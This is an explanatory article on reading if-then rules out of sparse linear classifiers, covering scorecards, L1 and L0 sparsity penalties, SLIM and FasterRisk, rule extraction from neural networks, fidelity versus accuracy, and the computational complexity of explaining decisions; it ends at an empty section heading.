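# Reading rules out of sparse linear classifiers, and how far this scales

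## Linear classifiers, rules and what "readable" means

A linear classifier sorts cases into classes by adding up weighted evidence. Each case, which may be an email, a patient or a genome, comes with a list of features, and each feature has a weight, a number that the training procedure picks to fit labelled examples. The classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold:

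score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the features and the w's are their weights. A case goes into one class if its score reaches the threshold and into the other if it doesn't. Credit scoring is a familiar use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, fits its models with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, and gives interpretability as a reason.

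People make that choice hoping that someone can look at the weights and state in a few if-then sentences what the classifier does. How well this works depends on the number of features and on what one means by reading a model.

### A filter with four features

For example, a small message filter might have four yes/no features, each equal to 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not.

| Feature | Points |
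|---|---|
| The message contains a link | 3 |
| The message mentions a prize | 2 |
| The message uses urgent wording | 2 |
| The sender is unknown | 1 |

The filter flags any message that scores 5 points or more. Suppose a message from a colleague's address reads "You have won a gift card, claim it here" and includes a link. The link adds 3 points and the prize adds 2, so the filter flags it. If a friend writes "Hurry, they draw the raffle prize at noon", with no link, the prize and the urgent wording add 2 points each, and the message gets through with 4. The same message from an unknown address would score 5 and be flagged. A scorecard is a linear classifier like this one, with few weights, usually small whole numbers that a person can add up.

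The four conditions in the table are atomic features, meaning that none of them is made up of other conditions. A literal is an atomic feature or its negation, so "contains a link" and "contains no link" are both literals. A conjunction joins literals with AND, and its length is the number of literals in it, so "link AND prize" has length two. A rule consists of a conjunction and the result when it holds, which may be a class ("if link AND prize, flag") or some points towards a score.

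A rule set joins its rules with OR, so one true rule is enough for the class. Logicians call this OR of ANDs a disjunctive normal form (DNF). In a rule list, the order matters. The reader starts at the top, the first rule whose conjunction holds decides the case, and a default at the bottom applies if no rule holds. The tenth rule of a list therefore applies only to cases that the first nine did not match, while a rule in a set means the same in any position. The message filter is neither a set nor a list, but one can rewrite it as a short rule set that makes the same decision on every message.

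### Working it out, understanding the parts, finding the faults

Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without settling what the word meant, and he distinguished several meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The message filter passes this test. Sparse models, in which few weights are non-zero, do better on it than dense ones. (This is different from sparse data, in which most feature values are zero.) *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term to sort models, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

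A linear model is not necessarily simulatable. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or an unwieldy rule list, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) puts the number of things a person can handle at once at seven, plus or minus two. Models with many inputs are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one, compared with 4% for the message filter's four inputs.

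The effort needed to read a set of rules depends on what the reader wants to work out. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes local complexity, the number of conditions in the rule that applies to a given case, from global complexity, which grows with the number of rules and their average length. A reader can see why a rule set flagged a message by finding one rule that matches, but to see why it let a message through, they have to check that every rule fails.

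Decomposability is a different property, which requires each input, weight and calculation to make sense by itself. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. In a filter with twenty thousand words as features, each weight still means something ("'lottery' adds 0.8"), but nobody will do the sum. The reverse is also possible, since if the four lines of the table read x₉, x₁₇, x₃₃ and x₂₀₄, the arithmetic is no harder, but the reader learns nothing about messages. Even when the features have good names, a weight is harder to interpret than it looks, because its meaning depends on which other features are in the model. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

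Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, such as whether it converges and whether the solution is unique. To someone deciding whether to use a finished model, it matters more whether a person who knows the subject can check the model for faults. Lipton gives an example from Caruana and colleagues, who described a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct for the data, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Test accuracy could not expose the fault, since the patients in the test data had received the same care, but a doctor could notice it by seeing that asthma lowers the score.

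The message filter has a fault of this kind too. A link and urgent wording add up to 5 points whoever the sender is, so the filter will flag a known clinic that writes "please confirm today" above a booking link. A reader can find this fault with one look at the weights. Ruling out other faults is harder, because a combination of features can cause a fault even when each feature looks sensible on its own. Four yes/no features have 16 possible combinations, which a reader could check by hand, but thirty have more than a billion.

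### Rules that come after the model

Some models are readable as trained, so people can read the same model that makes the decisions. The message filter is one example. Rudin gives another, a model of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes, and reports that it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. The alternative is to train a model that nobody can read and then extract rules that describe it. The extracted rules are a second model, and Rudin objects that anyone looking for an error now has two models to troubleshoot.

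Rule extraction goes back to work on neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s. A unit in such a network works roughly like a linear classifier, adding up weighted inputs and becoming active if the sum exceeds a threshold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore treated each unit as either on or off and looked for the combinations of inputs that switch it on. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, fed cases to a network, recorded its answers and grew a decision tree (a branching series of tests) that reproduced them, without examining the network's units. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the existing methods, among other things by how far they look inside the network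 and by the quality of their rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline that they tentatively attributed to fading interest in neural networks, and a recent revival.

The length of extracted rule sets was a problem from the start. Towell and Shavlik ran a version of an earlier extraction method on a network that recognises promoters, the short stretches of DNA that initiate the expression of a gene. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total, or about five per rule. A person can follow any one of those rules, but following all 322 together is harder. Towell and Shavlik judged the set much less likely to be comprehensible than the shorter sets from their own method.

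### Accuracy and fidelity

Extracted rules are judged on accuracy and fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the true label. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules agree with the classifier they describe, whether or not the classifier is right.

Suppose someone sums up the message filter as "it flags messages with links". This rule agrees with the filter on 13 of the 16 possible messages, so its fidelity is 81% if all 16 are equally common. For the other three, the filter doesn't flag a message with only a link (3 points) or only a link and an unknown sender (4 points), but it does flag a message with no link and all three other features (5 points). Fidelity doesn't measure how well the rule identifies unwanted messages. If the filter is wrong about those three kinds of message, the rule is more accurate than the filter.

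Something like this happens with real data. Craven and Shavlik measured both quantities on test cases for four tasks, and trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard program.

| Task | Network accuracy | Extracted tree: accuracy | Extracted tree: fidelity | C4.5 tree: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
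| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

On promoters, the extracted tree disagreed with the network on about one sequence in seven, but its accuracy was only three points lower. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. These figures imply that only the tree was right on nearly 6% of the sequences, and only the network on nearly 9%.

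The extracted trees were also more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the gap on promoters was not statistically significant. Imitating a better model does not always help. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear copy matched the network with an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, below the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of a plain linear model trained on the costs themselves. This is partly because least squares already finds the linear model that best fits the training costs, so a linear copy of another model cannot fit those data better. A tree-growing program is not guaranteed to find the best tree, and it runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, where TREPAN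 could have the network label as many new cases as it needed.

An overall fidelity figure can also hide where the rules and the networks disagree. With Towell and Shavlik's own method, the rules for splice junctions (the points at which a cell cuts surplus DNA out of a gene's message) agreed with the networks on 93% of the training examples. Agreement was 95% where the networks were right but 31% where they were wrong. The 31% rests on few cases, since the networks erred on only about 3% of these examples, as calculated from those figures. Still, such low agreement on the errors is awkward for anyone who wants to read the rules to find the networks' faults.

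Perfect fidelity is possible for some networks, but it requires a longer rule list. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that turns a trained network into a complete rule list with 100% fidelity, and therefore with exactly the network's accuracy. A shorter list, made from a subset of those rules, is easier to understand but loses a little fidelity and accuracy. Rudin thinks an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because it would then be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) holds that extraction after training leaves a fidelity gap that no method can remove, and proposes networks whose weights, under certain conditions, translate exactly into a logical formula. The complete lists from *NN2Rules* contradict both claims, but the objection still applies to lists short enough to read, which are the ones people want.

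Rules with high fidelity to a model may also use different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores with race among its features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score computed without race could produce the same pattern. Someone checking extracted rules for faults may therefore find a fault that the original model doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

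The message filter avoids these difficulties because it is small and readable as trained. Anyone can work out its score, each of its weights has a plain meaning, and a reader can check all 16 cases in about fifteen minutes. Real classifiers may have thousands or millions of features, and as the number grows, they may lose some of these three kinds of readability before others.

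## How sparsity penalties shorten a linear classifier

Ordinary training gives nearly every feature a non-zero weight, because even an irrelevant feature correlates slightly with the labels by chance. A filter that uses twenty thousand words as features would have about twenty thousand non-zero weights. To shorten the classifier, we add a penalty on the weights to the quantity that training minimises. A feature then keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

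### Why the L1 penalty sets weights to zero

Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With labels y of +1 and −1, L1-penalised logistic regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here w·xᵢ is the weighted sum for the i-th training example, and b serves as the threshold. The first term, the logistic loss, is small when the examples score well on the correct side of the threshold. The second term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The user chooses λ, usually by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the fewest errors on examples held back from training. Statisticians call the method the lasso, the name Tibshirani gave its linear-regression version in 1996.

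An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. It makes weights smaller but hardly ever makes them exactly zero. To see why, suppose that raising a feature's weight from 0 to a small value w lowers the loss by about g × w, where g measures how useful the feature is alongside the others. Under L1, the same step adds λ × w to the penalty, so if g is below λ, the step raises the total of loss and penalty, and the weight stays at zero. Under L2, it adds λ × w², which is less than g × w if w is small enough, even for a nearly useless feature. That feature therefore gets a small weight, and the model stays long.

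The effect is easiest to calculate for linear regression by least squares, with uncorrelated features rescaled to the same spread. One can then work out each weight separately. If ŵ is the weight without a penalty, the L1 solution minimises ½(w − ŵ)² + λ|w|, which gives

w = sign(ŵ) × max(|ŵ| − λ, 0)

The weight moves towards zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero. This is called soft-thresholding. The table shows the result for four weights with λ = 0.5, alongside the results for an L2 penalty of ½λw² and an L0 penalty, which adds λ for every non-zero weight regardless of its size.

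| Weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

L1 and L0 keep the same two features here, but L1 also shrinks their weights. The first weight shrinks by 17% and the second by 42%, so a reader who compares them would think the first feature is 3.6 times as important as the second, when the ratio without a penalty was 2.5. The usual remedy is to retrain without the penalty on only the remaining features, which restores the weights to 3.0 and 1.2 in this example. Retraining this way can't recover useful features that the penalty removed, and a larger λ may remove more of them.

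L1 also has trouble with features that nearly duplicate each other. If two features are exact copies, weights of 2 and 0 produce the same scores as weights of 1 and 1, and the L1 penalty is the same either way, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, adds an L2 penalty, which is based on the squares of the weights. The squares sum to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the elastic net splits the weight between the copies. This makes the choice less arbitrary but the model longer, because both copies stay in it. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) used both methods to train classifiers that recognise advertisements among images on web pages, using 1,431 features. Over five training runs, the lasso kept between 103 and 128 features and the elastic net between 443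 and 588, with the same average test error of 2.7%.

### Counting features exactly

The L0 penalty increases with the number of terms a reader has to get through, and it does not shrink the weights of the terms that remain. The L1 penalty approximates L0 and is much easier to compute, but the two select the same features only under conditions that real data seldom meet.

L0 is hard because a feature's usefulness depends on which others are in the model, so in general we can't judge features one at a time as in the table. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100, and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) notes that limiting the number of non-zero weights makes the training problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance as the number of features grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one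 exists.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Exact methods give each feature a yes/no variable for whether it is in the model. This makes training an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The solver then searches by branch and bound. Suppose the best message filter found so far has a score of 0.12, where lower is better and both errors and features add to the score. The solver considers all the filters that leave out "contains a link" and solves an easier problem, in which the yes/no variables can also take fractions such as 0.3. Allowing fractions can't raise the lowest score, so the result is a lower bound for every filter without the link feature. If the bound is 0.15, none of these filters can beat 0.12, and the solver discards half of all possible feature sets at once. If the bound is 0.10, it splits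 the group again by a second feature.

When no group remains, the best model comes with a proof, called a certificate, that no other model has a lower objective value. If time runs out first, the user still has the best model so far and knows how far it could be from the optimum. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, which allowed an hour per model, the solver often found a good model early. But on the bigger data sets, including one of 4,601 emails with 57 features, that model could still have been far from the optimum when time ran out.

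Exact methods have since become much faster. In *Modeling with Categorical Features via Exact Fusion and Sparsity Regularisation*, Behdin, Benbaki and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with features such as ZIP codes, where each possible value has its own coefficient. Their method penalises both the number of non-zero coefficients and the number of distinct values among them. An off-the-shelf solver finds the optimum in minutes for about 100 coefficients, and their own exact algorithm can certify solutions with thousands. They also cite work from 2020 and 2022 that solved plain L0 linear regression to optimality with millions of variables.

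Those figures are for regression. For a wider family of models that includes logistic regression, computing the bounds has been the slow step. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) replaced a slow calculation in that step with a simpler gradient method. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) reported computing the bounds orders of magnitude faster still. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) moves the search itself to graphics processors, which work on many branches in parallel. Finding a certified optimum is therefore realistic today with thousands of features, and sometimes with far more. But the number of features is only a rough guide to difficulty, and extra requirements, such as whole-number weights, can make even small problems slow.

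### Scorecards from an integer program

Doctors used scorecards long before anyone could optimise them. Panels of experts agreed on the points for some, and for others statisticians rounded the weights of a logistic regression. SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model, produces the whole scorecard in one optimisation. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, define it as minimising

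share of training errors + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights) + ε × (sum of absolute weights)

over whole-number weights, for example from −10 to 10. The first term is the 0–1 loss, which counts a narrow miss the same as a wide one. The last is an L1 penalty too small to affect accuracy or the number of features. Its only job is to break ties, so that the solver prefers weights of 1 and 1 to the equivalent 2 and 2.

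SLIM counts errors and features directly, so C₀ is the smallest drop in training error rate that justifies including a feature. With C₀ = 0.01 and 1,000 training messages, a feature has to prevent at least ten errors. The lasso's λ has no such interpretation, and people have to tune it by trial and error. An integer program can also enforce hard limits, such as at most five features, at most 20% false alarms, or no negative weight for a known risk factor. The last of these could have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective, if someone had thought of asthma beforehand.

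Ustun and Rudin prove that for any linear classifier, there is a scorecard with whole-number weights that makes no more errors on the training data, provided the weights can take a wide enough range of values. The range needed depends on how close the nearest training examples lie to the classifier's boundary, and the proof does not guarantee this result for a range as small as −10 to 10.

One of their scorecards screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. They built it with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital from the records of 1,922 patients, each described by 33 yes/no features. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40. Women lose 6 points. The scorecard predicts apnea if the total is above 1.

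In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the scorecards detected 61.4% of the apnea cases, with false alarms for 20.9% of the other patients. The best lasso model within the doctors' limits used three features and detected only 29.3% of cases, but with false alarms for 8.6% of the other patients. The lasso needed at least eight features to detect as many cases as SLIM. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty and 30 features detected 66.0% at about the same false alarm rate as SLIM, so the limit of five features reduced the share of cases detected by nearly five percentage points.

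The laboratory's staff worked through typical patients with the scorecard and summarized it in two rules. The scorecard has only five lines and small whole numbers, but the rules don't match it exactly. The rule for men predicts apnea if the patient is 60 or older, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. The rule for women predicts apnea if the index is at least 40 and the patient either is 60 or older or has hypertension. The rule for men agrees with the scorecard, but the rule for women misses those who are 60 or older and have hypertension but have an index below 40. For example, a woman of 65 with hypertension and an index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is enough for the scorecard to flag her. The scorecard flags a woman if she meets at least two of three conditions: being 60 or older, having hypertension and having an index of at least 40.

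### How SLIM compared with other short models

Ustun and colleagues compared the first version of SLIM with nine other methods on six public data sets. The table shows the results for emails and web advertisements, including those for two methods from C5.0, the successor to the C4.5 tree program. Sizes are medians over five runs, except for the range in the advertisement column.

| Method | Spam: size | Spam: test error | Web ads: size | Web ads: test error |
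|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 18 weights | 7.4% | 14 weights | 3.6% |
| Lasso | 57 weights | 7.1% | 118 weights | 2.7% |
| C5.0 rules | 26 rules | 6.8% | 4 to 8 rules | 4.1% |
| C5.0 tree | 63 leaves | 7.7% | 10 leaves | 3.9% |

SLIM needed far fewer weights than the lasso to reach a similar error. Its advantage over rules and trees is harder to judge because weights, rules and leaves are not equally easy to read, and a single rule may contain several conditions.

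According to the paper's text, SLIM beats the lasso on five of the six data sets at every setting of the lasso's penalty, but in the paper's table the lasso has the lower average error on five of the six, mostly by small margins. In their more careful 2015 paper, Ustun and Rudin find that SLIM is always more accurate than the lasso at some model size, and that the lasso tends to be more accurate mainly when models are large. Both methods made no errors on a data set about poisonous mushrooms, but SLIM used 7 weights and the lasso used 21.

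In another comparison on the same 4,601 spam emails, SLIM had an error of 6.3% with 34 weights, and the lasso had an error of 10.0% with 28. The lasso's error in the earlier comparison was 7.1%. Differences in preparing the data or choosing the penalty must account for this difference of about three percentage points, which is far larger than the earlier gap between SLIM and the lasso. SLIM's inventors ran both comparisons. The results establish fairly well that penalizing the number of features directly gives shorter linear models, but they don't settle which method is more accurate.

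### From yes-or-no answers to risks

SLIM's 0–1 loss fits a single decision, and its total gives little indication of how likely the outcome is. Its successor, RiskSLIM, uses the logistic loss with the L0 penalty and whole-number weights, so that each total corresponds to an estimated risk. But RiskSLIM can be slow to fit. Liu and colleagues, who built FasterRisk as an alternative, gave it 15 minutes per model. It ran out of time on the mushroom data for models with more than seven features, on the COMPAS data for more than two, and on credit data from FICO for more than one. They suggest that the cause is large numbers of highly correlated features.

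Training a lasso and rounding its weights takes less computation than solving the integer program, but it works badly. Liu and colleagues show why with an example in which the lasso's weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding removes half of the features and makes the largest weight equal to the next two. This adds to the distortion from the L1 penalty, which had already shrunk the weights.

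FasterRisk avoids both the integer program and the lasso, and works in three steps.

1. It selects features by beam search. Starting from an empty model, it tries adding each feature in turn, keeps the ten best one-feature models, extends each of them by a second feature, keeps the ten best results and continues up to the size that the user has set. Weights stay between −5 and 5, but need not be whole numbers yet.
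2. It builds a pool of alternatives by swapping one feature of the best model for another, and keeps every swap that raises the loss by no more than a set tolerance, usually 30%.
3. It multiplies the weights of each model in the pool by up to 20 different factors before rounding, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The rounding goes one weight at a time, up or down, so that later choices can make up for earlier ones.

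Multiplying the weights before rounding preserves more of the differences in their sizes. In the example, multiplying the six weights by 3.45 brings the largest to 5. They then round to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so all six features stay in the classifier. Dividing the total by 3.45 before converting it into a risk undoes the change of scale, so the user sees only small whole numbers and a conversion table.

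One of the resulting scorecards estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. It adds 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin and 3 for an age of 60 or more, and subtracts 5 for a sharply defined margin and 2 for an oval shape. For a patient under 60, a lesion whose only listed feature is an irregular shape gets 4 points and an estimated risk of 64.8%, while one whose only listed feature is a sharply defined margin gets −5 points and an estimated risk of 10.6%.

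Liu and colleagues report that FasterRisk finished within minutes and ranked cases by risk better than RiskSLIM on both training and test data, even when they allowed RiskSLIM an hour. They attribute the better ranking to the multiplication, which lets FasterRisk choose among far more scorecards. Unlike RiskSLIM, however, FasterRisk cannot certify that its scorecard is optimal. Its beam search relies on the assumption that a good five-feature model contains a good four-feature model, so it can miss features that are useful only together. There is a proven limit on how much the loss can grow during rounding, but none on how far the selected features are from the best ones.

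The pool from the second step often contains several scorecards that predict about equally well. For breast lesions, a second scorecard drops the oval shape and adds a point for age 45 or more, with almost the same test performance. Liu and colleagues present this as a benefit because a doctor can pick the version that makes most sense. But since scorecards with different features can perform about equally well, a feature's presence on one is weak evidence that the feature matters.

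### What a penalty does not count

In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) treat the number of terms as one of several qualities that make a model readable, along with weights that are easy to compare and signs that agree with what experts already know. They also mention a concern that very sparse models oversimplify complicated problems.

One of the early SLIM scorecards is hard to interpret even though it uses only 14 of 108 features. Ustun and colleagues trained it to predict which 17-year-olds raised in out-of-home care would commit a violent crime. Having no father or stepfather adds 1 point. For boys with neither, a second line adds another point, and for girls with neither, a third line subtracts 10. A reader has to combine the three lines to find that having no father or stepfather raises a boy's score by 2 and lowers a girl's by 9.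 Ustun and colleagues describe the points as meaningful and in agreement with experts' intuition, but it is hard to see what intuition would explain a drop of 9 points.

An L0 penalty treats "no father or stepfather" and "girl with no father or stepfather" equally, although the second combines two conditions. It would also give the same penalty to a feature with an uninformative name like x₂₀₄. SLIM lets the user set a separate penalty for each feature. For example, the user can require an obscure measurement to improve training accuracy by two percentage points more than a familiar one would before it enters the model. Someone who knows the subject has to set these penalties one feature at a time, which is practical for the 33 features of the apnea data but not for twenty thousand words.

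## Rewriting a weighted sum as if-then rules

When the sleep laboratory's staff turned their five-line scorecard into if-then rules by hand, they missed a group of women whom the scorecard flags. If all the features are yes/no conditions, a mechanical procedure can find rules that match a linear classifier on every possible case, but it may produce an enormous number of them.

### The message filter as three rules

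The message filter gives 3 points for a link, 2 for a prize, 2 for urgent wording and 1 for an unknown sender, and it flags a message at 5 points. To convert it, we look for sets of features that reach 5 points but fall short if we remove any one feature. There are three such sets, and each becomes a rule:

- If link AND prize, flag.
- If link AND urgent wording, flag.
- If prize AND urgent wording AND unknown sender, flag.

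Together, the rules flag the same 7 of the 16 possible messages as the filter. Logicians call a conjunction an implicant of a class if it guarantees that class whatever the other features are. A prime implicant is one that loses this guarantee if we drop any of its literals. "Link AND prize AND unknown sender" is an implicant but not a prime one, because the first two literals are enough.

We can also write rules for the messages that get through. The four features are worth 8 points in total, so a message gets through if the features it lacks are worth at least 4. This gives four rules with two conditions each: no link and no prize; no link and no urgent wording; no link and a known sender; and no prize and no urgent wording. With both rule sets, a reader can justify either decision by finding one rule that holds.

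Negative weights must first be rewritten as positive ones. Suppose the filter also subtracts 2 points if the message is a reply to one the recipient sent. This has the same effect as adding 2 points to every message that is *not* a reply and raising the threshold from 5 to 7. All the weights are now positive, and "not a reply" is one of the literals. Each of the three old rules now also requires this literal, and a fourth rule flags any message with a link, a prize and urgent wording, whether or not it is a reply.

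For longer lists of features, a program can sort the literals by weight and add them one at a time, largest first, until the total reaches the threshold. These literals form the first rule. The program then backtracks, replacing the last literal it added with smaller ones, and abandons a branch when the remaining weights can't bring the total up to the threshold. It doesn't need to check whether a set is minimal, because the last literal added has the smallest weight in the set and the total was too low without it. Removing any other literal would lower the total by at least as much.

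### When the rules multiply

A classifier with 21 yes/no features worth 1 point each and a threshold of 11 is a majority vote. It fits on one line as a sum, but writing it as an OR of ANDs requires 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each.

No shorter set of rules can reproduce the majority vote over 21 features. A rule that covers a case with exactly 11 features present must require all 11, because if it left one out, it would also cover a case with only the other ten, which the classifier rejects. Each of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 features out of 21 therefore needs its own rule. For a majority vote over 41 features, the number of rules is about 269 billion.

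Equal weights are the worst case. No prime implicant can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem there can be at most as many as there are ways to choose half of the n features (rounded down if n is odd). For 21 features, this is again 352,716. At the other extreme, suppose that each of the 21 weights is twice the one before (1, 2, 4 and so on). Each weight then exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, and 21 rules are enough, whatever the threshold. So the length of the rule set depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weight as well as on the number of features. Text classifiers, in which many words each matter a little, are closer to the majority vote.

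An M-of-N rule is a compact way to write a majority vote. It holds if at least M of N listed conditions hold, as in "at least 11 of these 21". AND and OR are the special cases N-of-N and 1-of-N. The exact rule for women in the apnea scorecard is a 2-of-3 rule, because each of the three conditions adds 4 points to a woman's score.

An "at least 2 of 3" rule can be exact even when the weights aren't equal. With weights of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 and a threshold of 1.5, any two features are enough and no single one is. Larger differences cause errors. For the message filter, "at least 2 of link, prize and urgent wording" gives the right answer on 15 of the 16 possible messages. It fails on messages like the friend's note about the raffle, which has a prize and urgent wording but no link, and comes from a known sender. Matching the filter exactly takes a rule with two pieces: a link with at least 1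 of prize and urgent wording, or a prize, urgent wording and an unknown sender together. As the weights become more varied, the number of pieces may grow until the weighted sum is easier to read than the rule.

Towell and Shavlik's own extraction method avoids this by approximating the weights. It groups a unit's weights by size and replaces each weight with its group's average, so all conditions in a group count equally. The resulting rules are short, but their outputs can differ from the network's if the weights within a group vary too much.

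### Explaining one decision

A sufficient reason can explain why the filter blocked one message without listing the whole rule set. It is a set of the case's own feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that, for a linear classifier, one can find the shortest sufficient reason by sorting.

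The raffle message got through with 4 points. If we knew nothing about it, its score could be as high as 8. We fix its features one at a time, starting with the one that lowers this maximum most. The missing link lowers it to 5, which would still be enough for a flag. The known sender lowers it to 4, which is too low for one. The shortest sufficient reason is therefore "no link AND known sender". It leaves out the prize and the urgent wording because they count against the decision to let the message through.

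Taking the largest contributions first always finds the smallest set of weights that exceeds a target, because every feature adds exactly one to the length of the reason. The problem resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. The method also works for numerical features with known limits and for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one piece of evidence per feature. An earlier approach first compiled the entire naive Bayes classifier into a logical diagram. In tests by Marques-Silva and colleagues, this compilation succeeded for only 9 of 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

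A decision may have many sufficient reasons, even if we count only those from which no feature can be dropped. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed them for 94,174 cases from 37 data sets and found an average of about 29,200 per case. Their program stopped at a million for any one case, so the true average may be higher. In the majority vote, a case with all 21 features present has 352,716 reasons of equal length, and the classifier gives no basis for preferring one over another. The reason a person sees then depends largely on how the program breaks ties.

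One response is to count how often each feature appears across all the reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues used such counts to check Anchor, a program that looks for a short rule around a single case but doesn't guarantee that the rule always holds. In more than 2,000 cases from two data sets, one about income and one about spam, Anchor's rule contained none of the features that appear most often in the reasons. They take this as a sign that those rules are less trustworthy, though they call the count a heuristic.

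### What a computer can work out quickly

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing kinds of models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their decisions. The table shows their results for three questions. "Fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin.

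| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features we must change to alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How short can a sufficient reason be? | Fast | NP-complete | Believed harder than NP-complete |
| If we fix some features, how many of the possible cases are positive? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

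#P-complete problems are the hardest in a class of counting problems, and computer scientists widely believe them to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Linear classifiers are never harder than neural networks in this table, which fits the common view that they are easier to interpret. They are easier than decision diagrams on the second question but harder on the third.

The result for counting is less of a problem for scorecards than it looks, because it relies on weights that may have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the features one by one and tally how many combinations produce each total, which is quick even for hundreds of features.

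Questions about the whole classifier can be hard even when the same question about one case is easy. Suppose all weights are positive whole numbers and some feature is worth 1 point. That feature can change a decision only if some combination of the other features adds up to exactly one point below the threshold. Checking whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, although the tally again makes it quick for small weights. For a single case, we only need to compute the score with and without the feature. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives a formal framework for comparing the two kinds of question in decision trees, linear models and neural networks.

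Computing time is a poor guide to whether a person can use the answer. Sorting finds a shortest reason for a majority vote almost instantly, but that reason still has 11 conditions. With thousands of features of similar weight, it might have hundreds. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and what people commonly believe, and do not claim that their measure is the right notion.

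The definitions also treat every combination of feature values as possible, so reasons can be longer than necessary when features are strongly related. If every message that mentions a prize also contained a link, "prize" alone would be enough to explain why the filter flagged one of them. The formal definition would still require "link AND prize", to rule out messages that mention a prize but have no link, even though such messages never occur.

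### Boxes under a plane

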